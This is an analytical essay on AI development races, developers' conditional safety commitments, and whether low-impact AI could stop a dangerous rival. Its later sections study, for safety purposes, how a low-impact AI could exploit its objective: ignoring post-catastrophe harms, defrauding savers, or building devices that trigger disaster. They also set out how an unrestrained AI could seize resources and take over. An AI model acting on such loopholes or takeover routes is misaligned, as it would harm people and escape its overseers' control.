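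The inputs of 18 months and 75% come from a worked example that the AI Futures Project offered only to make its proposals concrete. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly half of their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that hard, but it doesn't explain why they would.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, and κ is refitted, the hurdle is 1.7% a month. That is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, but a common rule then lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because the labs would spend more than half on research even without a contest.

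### When rivals speed up instead

In the table, the rivals slow down when one lab holds back. This depends on how large the prize is. A rival's gain from being a month faster, as a share of what it already expects to get, is proportional to

q = Πp(1 − p) / (Πp + W)

When A drops out, the chance of winning, p, rises from a third to a half for each of its two rivals. The contest between them is now closer, so a month's head start changes the odds more, and the top of the fraction grows. But each rival also expects to win more and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes the bottom grow too. With a prize of 3W, as in Gan's calibration, q falls from 0.33 to 0.30 and the rivals slow down. With a prize of only half of W, q rises from 0.095 to 0.100 and they speed up.

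Gan finds that when one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if Π is greater than N(N − 2)W and speed up if it is smaller. With only A and B, B always slows down. With three labs, the threshold is 3W, which is exactly the calibrated value of Π, so a small step back by one lab has almost no effect on the others. With five labs, the threshold is 15W. If A drops out altogether, the same formula gives a threshold of W for three labs and 11W for five. A's restraint is therefore more likely to speed up its rivals when there are more labs.

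The contest also leaves out the money B gains when A's customers switch to it, because each lab has a fixed supply of computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous that AI is depends on the number of firms. Above a critical number, firms race to build powerful AI even though each expects to be worse off for reaching it.

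### The same contest with a low-footprint lab

Gan's numbers also give a rough estimate for a lab that limits its footprint instead of its research. The 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, and each of the three labs contributes a third. If a perfect impact penalty removes A's third and A stays just as competitive, its rivals have no reason to change their speed, and the risk falls to 60%. If the penalty makes A's product so unattractive that A drops out, each rival has more to lose, so they cut their research to about 35% and the risk is slightly lower, at 56%.

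Both figures are probably too optimistic. An impact penalty restrains a system in use but may do little about the danger of training a more capable one. That danger accounts for half of the hazard in Gan's full-speed race. If A removes only the other half of its own hazard, the risk is 69%.

A safer system also gives A less reason to slow its research. In the model, a lab holds back from spending all it can on research only because its own research adds hazard. Without that hazard, A goes as fast as possible. Gan finds a milder version of this effect when every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. A low-footprint developer could easily become the fastest researcher in the industry, and its rivals would learn from its results.

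### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Methods and results spread from a leading developer to its rivals, a process economists call diffusion. This happens through published papers, employees who change jobs, theft, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

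Even if developer A's system has an impact penalty, rival developer B could train on any answer the system gives a customer, and B can copy the ability without copying the penalty. If A's system does fewer kinds of work, B has somewhat fewer examples to learn from.

Diffusion also determines how long a leader can afford to stop. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower, each with a single national AI programme. The follower is behind by a capability gap G. It advances by its own research at speed a, and each month it also closes a share δ of the gap through diffusion. If the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

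dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens at

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u (unrelated to the task score) is what the follower gets from diffusion relative to what it gets from its own research at the moment of the halt.

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was moving at a + δG₀, so it lagged by G₀/(a + δG₀) months. At that speed it would catch up in the same number of months, but it slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. Catching up therefore takes (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the lag.

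Gan takes a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project. The factor is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress when the leader halts. The follower closes about two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. These inputs are also judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Diffusion would have to supply 94% of the progress if the lag were 4 months, and 58% if it were 8 months.

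A follower that relies entirely on its own research gets no slower as it approaches. In Gan's calculations it catches up in 6 months, or in 4.4 if it has as much computing power as the leader. A and B in the running example are equally able, so A has hardly any lead to live on. (The catch-up time also matters to agreements, since it limits how long one side has to answer the other's secret advance.)

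A leader can avoid being overtaken by slowing down instead of stopping. If the leader advances at speed ν and the follower's own research advances at speed a, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ. The follower never overtakes as long as ν is at least a. If ν is smaller, the follower eventually gets ahead unless the leader finishes first. In the full calibration, where both sides speed up over time, the leader needs to use only about 0.86% of its computing power for research to stay in front. The common rule for three domestic labs sets this share at 0.06%, which is so far below that level that a foreign follower would overtake after about 14 months.

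Slower diffusion would give the leader more room. Halving its rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Yet among the three labs in the contest, complete diffusion would be better. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

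### A pause by one country and a pause by both

The two-country model also has a result that favours unilateral restraint. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 27% if both pause for 12 months and spend the time on safety research, and to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months.

The leader uses its pause to learn how to make later systems safe, while the follower spends those months at capability levels that pose little hazard. The follower has caught up by the time the leader restarts, but its research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace, so the leader pulls ahead again and finishes first.

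Everything then depends on what happens when the leader finishes. In these figures Gan assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other one as well, for example by some defensive intervention. Gan states plainly that this is an assumption and not a result, and also reports what happens without it, when each country's programme stays dangerous until it is complete:

| | Risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Risk if both programmes run to completion |
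|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Leader spends 5% on research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Leader keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader does its research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Without the assumption, a pause by the leader alone lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points, so Rosenbacke and colleagues are nearly right that the world would be no safer. Even the two-year pause by both countries loses most of its benefit. In this scenario, the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate, and its programme eventually passes through the most dangerous levels of capability.

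The leader could reduce this risk by sharing what it learns. If the follower did safety research as fast as the leader does at full speed, the leader's 12-month pause would leave a risk of 62% instead of 94%. If the follower kept its slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%.

Even with the assumption, the risk ceiling and the rule about older models make matters worse, although each lowers the risk from the leader's own programme. They slow the leader late in the race, when capability is high, and let the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. In this model, a developer therefore does more good by holding back early than by waiting until its systems look alarming.

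The same figures give a rough estimate for a leader whose system carries no hazard, which is the most that an impact penalty could achieve. At full speed, the leader's programme has a 25% chance of causing no catastrophe. Dividing this out of the totals for the race leaves the risk from the follower alone, which is about 20% if the leader ends the danger when it finishes and about 96% if it doesn't. A defensive intervention large enough to shut down another country's AI programme would change the world a great deal, and an impact penalty would penalise all of that change.

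## What developers have promised to do if rivals do not follow

The race models depend on an assumption about what a careful company does when its rivals refuse to slow down. Some AI companies have said publicly what they would do. Their safety frameworks list dangerous abilities that a future model might have and the safeguards the company would put in place if it did. Some frameworks also include a clause about competitors who skip those safeguards.

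The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with comparably dangerous abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the most careless developer. But if every careful company followed the same rule, their safeguards could all fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

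Google DeepMind is vaguer about what it would do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it argues that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer of similarly capable systems adopts them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on what the others do.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic made the strongest promise of the three. In September 2023 it promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. But the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the October 2024 version went further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total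 risk. If it did so, it would also admit how high that risk was and press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps that appendix and argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

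Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had previously presented some of the industry-wide measures as its own commitments. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic still promises to keep certain protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

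The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Under the industry list, developers should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development and publish risk reports. Anthropic says of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

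The appendix sets out three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic will do. The last row of this table is the case that the appendix leaves open:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors can make strong arguments that their systems are safe | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed to do so |
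| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The two commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But in the running example, where B is as capable as A and builds without the limit, A would be in the last row.

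Anthropic has to delay for safety's sake only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, or "strong evidence" that all close competitors are careful. If it has four close competitors and is 90% sure that each is careful, independently of the others, it is only 66% sure that all four are. That is enough to make holding back worthwhile in the assurance game described earlier, where the threshold was 50%, but few people would call it strong evidence.

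Anthropic's original promise lasted 29 months. Anthropic says that the situation it feared, having to pause while others went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice, not because of a particular rival release. This suggests that a developer can abandon unilateral restraint well before competition forces it to.

### Why willing companies still do not stop

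At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, saying "I would prefer that," but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why agreement is so hard. As in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms race under the threat of a shared disaster. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so a firm that stops alone falls behind without removing the danger.

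Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 4% but carry a 5% chance of disaster. If its rival has already stopped, the firm does better to stop too. So if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, either can stop first, knowing the other will follow. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm then goes past this point, even without an enforceable agreement.

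That is more hopeful than Amodei's remark, but it assumes that each firm sees the other's decision at once and that a firm can never restart once it stops. Neither assumption holds for real companies, which can announce a pause, continue some of their research in private and restart whenever they like.

Many of the companies' staff share Amodei's view. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 statement warning that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories asked the US government to help develop the means to slow down together. They did not ask for a pause, and some doubted that deliberate pacing would work.

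Two months later, Amodei (2026) made a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals did, but limits on the speed of progress were to wait for coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. He noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

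In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is compatible with what he said in Davos, where the question assumed that everyone else would pause, but it shows how much his answer depended on that assumption.

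### The White House accord

The industry's most prominent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

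The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
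- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not specify what an auditor must test. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, could still punish a company that breaks a public promise.

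Unlike the competitor clauses, the signatories' promises do not depend on what rivals do. The signatories say they are committed to the controls whether or not the law comes to require them. But the accord requires much less of them. It does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, so a signatory can comply fully without losing ground to rivals.

Gan finds that this omission could also weaken the audits. If the audits made safety research more productive, labs in the model would feel safer and race faster, which would cancel 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. The accord also does not require companies to publish the audit results, so B might never learn how careful A had been.

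### How long a withheld capability stays rare

Promises are weaker evidence than conduct. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation. Just over six months later, in August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full version in November.

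Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

In both cases the developer held back for less than a year and released its system after somebody else had released something comparable, so withholding it did not keep the capability out of circulation for long. These are only two cases, and OpenAI had made copying easier by publishing a description of how GPT-2 worked. Neither system turned out to be very dangerous, and a developer that feared a real catastrophe might hold out for longer.

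In a more recent case, still under way, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic was using the time to move technical staff to safety and security.

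The delay shows that a company may do more than its published policy requires, but the sacrifice is limited. Smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. In Gan's contest between three evenly matched labs, falling six weeks behind would lower a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 31% if its rivals did not change their pace. Amodei called the delays costly, but Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

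Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. These limits would restrict future systems but would not by themselves slow OpenAI's present research.

### Whether a conditional promise is worth having

Critics take the competitor clauses as evidence that companies restrain themselves only until doing so becomes expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance.

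Amodei's defence is that a careful company improves its rivals by competing with them, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

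There is some evidence for this influence. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, then adopted the idea. But Anthropic had this influence with its older, stricter policy. This is good evidence that setting an example works, and much weaker evidence that Anthropic needed to make its restraint conditional to keep its influence.

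Game theory offers a better argument for conditions, because A's threat to abandon a limit can give B a reason to keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, if A holds back whatever happens, B gets 4 by dropping the limit and 3 by keeping it. Suppose instead that the game continues for a long time and A holds back only until B drops the limit. If B drops it, B gets 4 for a short while and 1 from then on, so B may prefer a lasting 3.

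Under this strategy, A holds back first and waits to see what B does, whereas Anthropic's clause commits it to matching its competitors' restraint only after it has strong evidence of that restraint. If A and B both wait for such evidence, neither starts holding back. Hassabis and Amodei described this position in Davos, with each willing to pause if the others did.

### What the clauses suggest about a low-footprint limit

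No company has promised a low-footprint limit in any of these documents. Their commitments mostly concern preventing the misuse and theft of models and testing how models behave. The closest commitment is in the accord, under which companies are asked to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". B's drug-discovery system would fall short of this standard if it took over other companies' servers without B intending it to, but not if it made large changes that B had approved or caused side effects that involved no computers.

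The usual argument for relaxing safeguards is also weaker for a low-footprint limit. Suppose five companies have models that could help a terrorist make a pathogen, and four of them refuse. The terrorist can use the fifth, so the four refusals may achieve very little. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old footnote. But if the danger is that a system causes a catastrophe by itself, a developer's limit removes that danger from its own system whatever its rivals do.

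A probably has stronger commercial reasons to drop its impact limit than a company has to drop a filter against biological weapons. The filter affects few paying customers, while an impact penalty makes the system less useful for many ordinary jobs. The companies have been most willing to make firm promises that put them at little competitive disadvantage. If that pattern holds, A would keep an impact penalty for a long time if the disadvantage were small, but would make a penalty with a large disadvantage depend on what its rivals do.

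Such a condition would be hard to apply. A can test whether B's public model refuses dangerous requests, but testing will not easily reveal whether B's training objective includes an impact penalty. A might therefore wrongly suspect that B has no limit and drop its own.

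## Why a low-footprint AI cannot stop a dangerous rival

Suppose A keeps its limit whatever B does. A's AI is as able as B's, but the impact penalty would discourage it from stepping in if B's system got out of control, because preventing a catastrophe changes the world about as much as causing one.

### The penalty for a rescue

In the objective U = u − μR, the baseline is the world where nobody managed to switch the AI on. If B's system destroys that world, a world where everyone survives is very far from it.

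Suppose A gives its AI the task of stopping B's system, with u = 1 for success, u = 0 for doing nothing, and μ = 10. Stopping B's system has an impact of R = 0.5, the value R would have if it measured only the change in the probability of catastrophe and the AI cut that probability from 50% to zero. Acting scores u − μR = 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4 and doing nothing scores 0, so the AI does nothing.

The more likely the catastrophe is, the lower the AI scores for preventing it. With μ at 10, a 5% chance of catastrophe gives R = 0.05 and a score of 0.5, so the AI acts. If the catastrophe is certain, R = 1 and the score is −9, so the AI does not act. It helps only when the chance is below 10%.

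A could lower μ to any value below 2, which would make the rescue worthwhile. At 1.9, the rescue scores 0.05. But R measures only the size of a change, not whether it is good. Suppose A later gives the same AI a drug-discovery task, and one plan would earn the full task score by taking over computers that run a country's power grid, with a 50% chance of a long blackout. If that also counts as R = 0.5, the plan scores 0.05 and beats doing nothing. The AI would still prefer a gentler plan that worked well, since one with u = 0.95 and R = 0.1 scores 0.76. But if no gentler plan scores above 0.05, the AI chooses the harmful one.

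Another option is to keep μ high and exempt the good consequences of a rescue from the penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *low impact* uses the example of an AI that paints all cars pink to show the difficulty. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the AI should not try to prevent that. But if the designer exempts everything that follows from finishing the task, the AI may use pink paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, and their later effects will be exempt too.

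Yudkowsky considers exempting from the penalty only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. If an AI painted a car, the owner noticing would be exempt, but runaway nanomachines would not, because very few ways of painting a car lead to them. He is unsure this works, because an AI shutting down a nuclear plant should try to release less radioactivity than is typical. The rule looks even worse for stopping a rival. Most ways for an AI to stop B may involve seizing control of other people's computers, in which case the rule would exempt the behaviour that A built the penalty to prevent.

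Changing the baseline does not help much either. If change were measured against the world as it was when the AI started, A's AI would have a reason to stop B, but it would also have a reason to stop everyone else, as Naiff and Goel warned. Turner describes the dilemma in *Towards a New Impact Measure*: an AI penalized for all effects on the world tries to stop other agents from having any, while an AI not penalized for other agents' effects can get those agents to cause harmful effects on its behalf.

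Turner's attainable utility preservation, which compares each action with doing nothing for one step, gives a slightly different result. If A's AI already has the power to stop B, waiting one step usually leaves that power intact, so the AI may receive only a small penalty for using it early. The AI is penalized mainly for acquiring the power, for instance by gaining access to B's network. To avoid this larger penalty, A would have to give its AI the power in advance, which would make any flaw in the penalty much more dangerous.

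### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein found a way for low-impact AIs to produce one very large effect. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could deflect it but do not know where to aim. A single low-impact AI would not tell them, because saving the planet would be a huge departure from the baseline.

People therefore use two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's task is to give the correct x-coordinate for the laser, and its objective counts only worlds in which Bob is switched off. In those worlds nobody has the correct y-coordinate, so the laser misses whichever x-coordinate Alice gives. Giving the correct one changes almost nothing in those worlds, so Alice gives it. Bob gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. People enter both numbers and deflect the asteroid.

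If a random y-coordinate would hit the asteroid one time in a million, Alice's R is about 0.000001. With μ at 10, Alice scores 0.99999 for the right answer. If Alice had to count the real effect of its answer, R would be about 1 and its score would be about −9.

Some readers of Armstrong's original post, *high impact from low impact* (2015), objected that a clever AI would suspect the trick. If Alice used its real beliefs and thought Bob's answer had a 20% chance of arriving, R would be 0.2 and its score would be −1, so it would refuse. It would cooperate only if it thought the chance was below 10%. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by building the condition into the objective instead of deceiving the AI. The objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off, so Alice can give the right answer even when it is almost certain that Bob is on.

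That creates a different problem, which another reader illustrated with a Ponzi scheme. In the worlds Alice cares about, the asteroid hits, so any harm that would come after the collision never happens. Alice could raise money for more computers by defrauding savers who would not want their money back before then, and count this as almost no impact. The laser then works, so the savers survive and discover the fraud. An AI that plans on the assumption that B will destroy the world could likewise ignore any harm that would come after that date.

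The method also needs Alice and Bob to stay ignorant of each other's activity in practice. If they are robots that can see each other working, each has to act as if the other were off while observing that it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein expect them to invent complicated explanations for what they see, and their behaviour becomes undefined.

Armstrong found what he called a critical flaw soon after the first post. In *high impact from low impact continued*, he points out that Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Alice's objective puts no limit on what the robot does if Bob is on, and Bob really is on. He suggests penalising Alice if a superintelligent observer could tell from Alice's output alone that Bob's status matters. He thought the idea had potential but needed more work. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar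 rule, under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. They found no easy way to exclude such rules.

Even a bare coordinate may not be safe. In a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that people with a full mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid could simply give the problem to a safe AI that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, the coordinate could affect the world through a mechanism nobody intended.

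Two such AIs could protect people from B if the problem had the same form as the asteroid problem. Suppose a government knows that a rogue project is running in a hidden data centre and has the police to shut it down, but does not know where the data centre is. One AI could supply the latitude and another the longitude.

A yes-or-no answer can be split too. Let Q be the question that matters, such as whether B's system is about to escape, and let H be a hard but unimportant question whose answer, as far as people know, is equally likely to be yes or no. One AI reports whether Q and H have the same answer, and the other reports the answer to H. People learn nothing about Q from either report alone, but they can work out its answer from the two together.

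In both cases people must already have the equivalent of the laser. B can also move its project once it learns that someone is looking, whereas an asteroid follows a fixed path. Stopping an able opponent would probably take many steps, with the AIs observing results and adjusting their plans, and Armstrong and Levinstein's method does not work under those conditions. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* tries to extend the method by having the two AIs design the motivation of a robot that moves around and observes. In that version the laser only cuts the odds of a collision by a factor of about ten, which keeps the change in probability within a set limit. A tenfold cut in the risk from B would still be extremely valuable, if anyone could make the extension work.

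### Yudkowsky's argument against weak actions

Yudkowsky's broader argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) applies to any attempt to use a safe AI to stop other developers. He calls an action pivotal if it prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. He expects five other developers to be able to build such an AI about two years after the leading developer can. If all the powerful developers hold back together, they only delay the date, unless progress in computer hardware and software also stops everywhere.

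A developer therefore gains little by building an AI that is merely harmless. Yudkowsky writes that a sponge would do if all you wanted was an object that does nothing dangerous, but it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory, his stock example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later.

An AI would have to be very powerful to stop a dangerous rival. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. People cannot do anything comparable today, because the developers they would have to stop are roughly as capable as they are. The AI would have to devise methods that people could not, and an AI able to do that could also kill everyone if its design were flawed. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core that melts down unless its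 safety features keep working. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop a dangerous rival.

By "weak" Yudkowsky means limited in ability, and A's AI is not weak in that sense. It may be as capable as B's, with only the penalty holding it back. It may well be able to stop B, but it will not do so unless A loosens the penalty, and everyone's safety would then depend on the AI's other design features.

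Paul Christiano disputes the idea that a single action has to eliminate the danger. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that well-behaved AIs can reduce it by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and consuming the "free energy" that a dangerous AI might have used to grow explosively. Free energy means unclaimed opportunities, such as insecure computers or profits that nobody has made. Christiano also expects AI to become very useful for research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. AI that can double the pace of AI research should also greatly speed up safety research.

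This exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. People cannot stop every dangerous project today, but with ten times as much safety research they might manage a good part of the job, and no single result would need to be pivotal. Christiano's approach would fail, though, if AI became dangerous before it could do much for safety research. That could happen even if both abilities improved gradually.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepts that no weak action by a single AI would be enough. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposes that many companies and states could each carry out part of the change, such as making their own share of the internet more secure. Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague, and asked what would happen to countries that refused to take part. That is a fair question about enforcement, but it doesn't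 show that every contribution to the plan must come from a dangerous AI.

Low-footprint AI is reasonably well suited to two of Christiano's three routes, doing research and helping with demonstrations. It cannot do much of the third, consuming free energy, because that means taking over opportunities on a large scale.

### Keeping up with a rival's influence

The third route is closely related to the strategy-stealing argument, which Christiano borrowed from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move, which never does harm in this game, and then use the second player's method. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

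In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that if a dangerous AI has a plan for gaining long-term influence, people with equally able AI on their side could use an equivalent plan to gain about as much influence for the resources they start with. They could decide later what to do with that influence. Under this assumption, people who start with 90% of the world's resources should end up with about 90% of the influence, and no dangerous AI could take over by outgrowing them.

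An AI with an impact penalty does not satisfy this assumption. If B's system buys data centres, wins allies and builds factories, A's AI would have to do much the same to keep up, and each step would raise R. Suppose people relying on low-footprint AI hold 90% of all resources and their holdings do not grow, while an unrestrained system starts with the other 10%. If the system's resources grow by 10% a year, it overtakes them after about 23 years. If its resources double every year, it overtakes them in a little over three. People could increase their resources by other means, but then their protection would not come from the low-footprint AI.

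In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggests that an action has objective impact to the extent that it changes which values control the world's resources. By that standard, an AI that stopped B's system from raising its share of them from 10% to 60% could have a very low impact, because everyone would keep their current share. Armstrong and Levinstein's R would be enormous for the same defence, because its baseline is the world in which B succeeds.

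Of the accounts of impact described here, Hubinger's is the most favourable to defence, but it would not give A an easy penalty to use. An AI that kept everyone's share exactly as it is today would also stop poor countries from growing richer. Hubinger wants to use the idea to check a decision-making method before anyone relies on it. The tester applies the method to many different goals in turn, records how much each goal gains, and takes the standard deviation of the gains. If three goals gain 2 each, the standard deviation is 0 and the method is neutral. If one gains 6 and the others nothing, the average gain is the same, but the standard deviation is 2.8 and the method favours that goal. A neutral method would help people keep their share only if they were free to use it as vigorously as B does.

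### Help that works through people

A's AI can still help people who then act for themselves, as long as the penalty exempts the result they want, as it did in Armstrong and Levinstein's stock-picking example.

Suppose A's safety researchers have a 1% chance of finding a reliable test for deception in AI models this year, and will announce it if they do. The AI may help them find the test, as long as the resulting world resembles one in which they found it by luck. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it takes something that might have happened anyway and makes it likely. They want the chance of success without the AI to be high enough that a world with the test would not be bizarre.

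This leaves more room than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Raising a 1% chance of success to near certainty is a very large gain, even though people could in principle have succeeded alone. It could improve everyone's safety about as much as A's own restraint does. In the earlier example, four unrestrained rivals that each carry a 10% risk create a total risk of 34%. If A's research cuts each rival's risk to 8%, the total falls to 28%, nearly as large a reduction as A achieved by making its own system perfectly safe.

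Detection tools could help in the same way if other people use them to find dangerous behaviour in B's system. A's AI only has to write the tools, which doesn't require breaking into B's computers.

Demonstrations work by changing what B believes. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, B gets 4 by building without the limit while A holds back, and 3 if both hold back. If B thinks its own system has a probability q of causing a disaster worth 0 to B, its expected payoff from building without the limit while A holds back falls to 4(1 − q), which is less than 3 when q is above 25%. A convincing demonstration could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Christiano recommends demonstrations but is not very optimistic about them. He expects no strong consensus about the danger before AI systems pose a real risk of catastrophe each year, and says the response to COVID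 lowered his confidence that the world would react well.

Advice is useful only if people can tell good advice from bad. Christiano thinks they often can, because in almost every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He takes Yudkowsky to believe that people could not check an AI's most important proposals, including proposals for safety research. Christiano's point seems right for a detection tool that people can test on models with known flaws. It is less reassuring for a theory about the behavior of much more capable systems, because people cannot test that theory until those systems exist.

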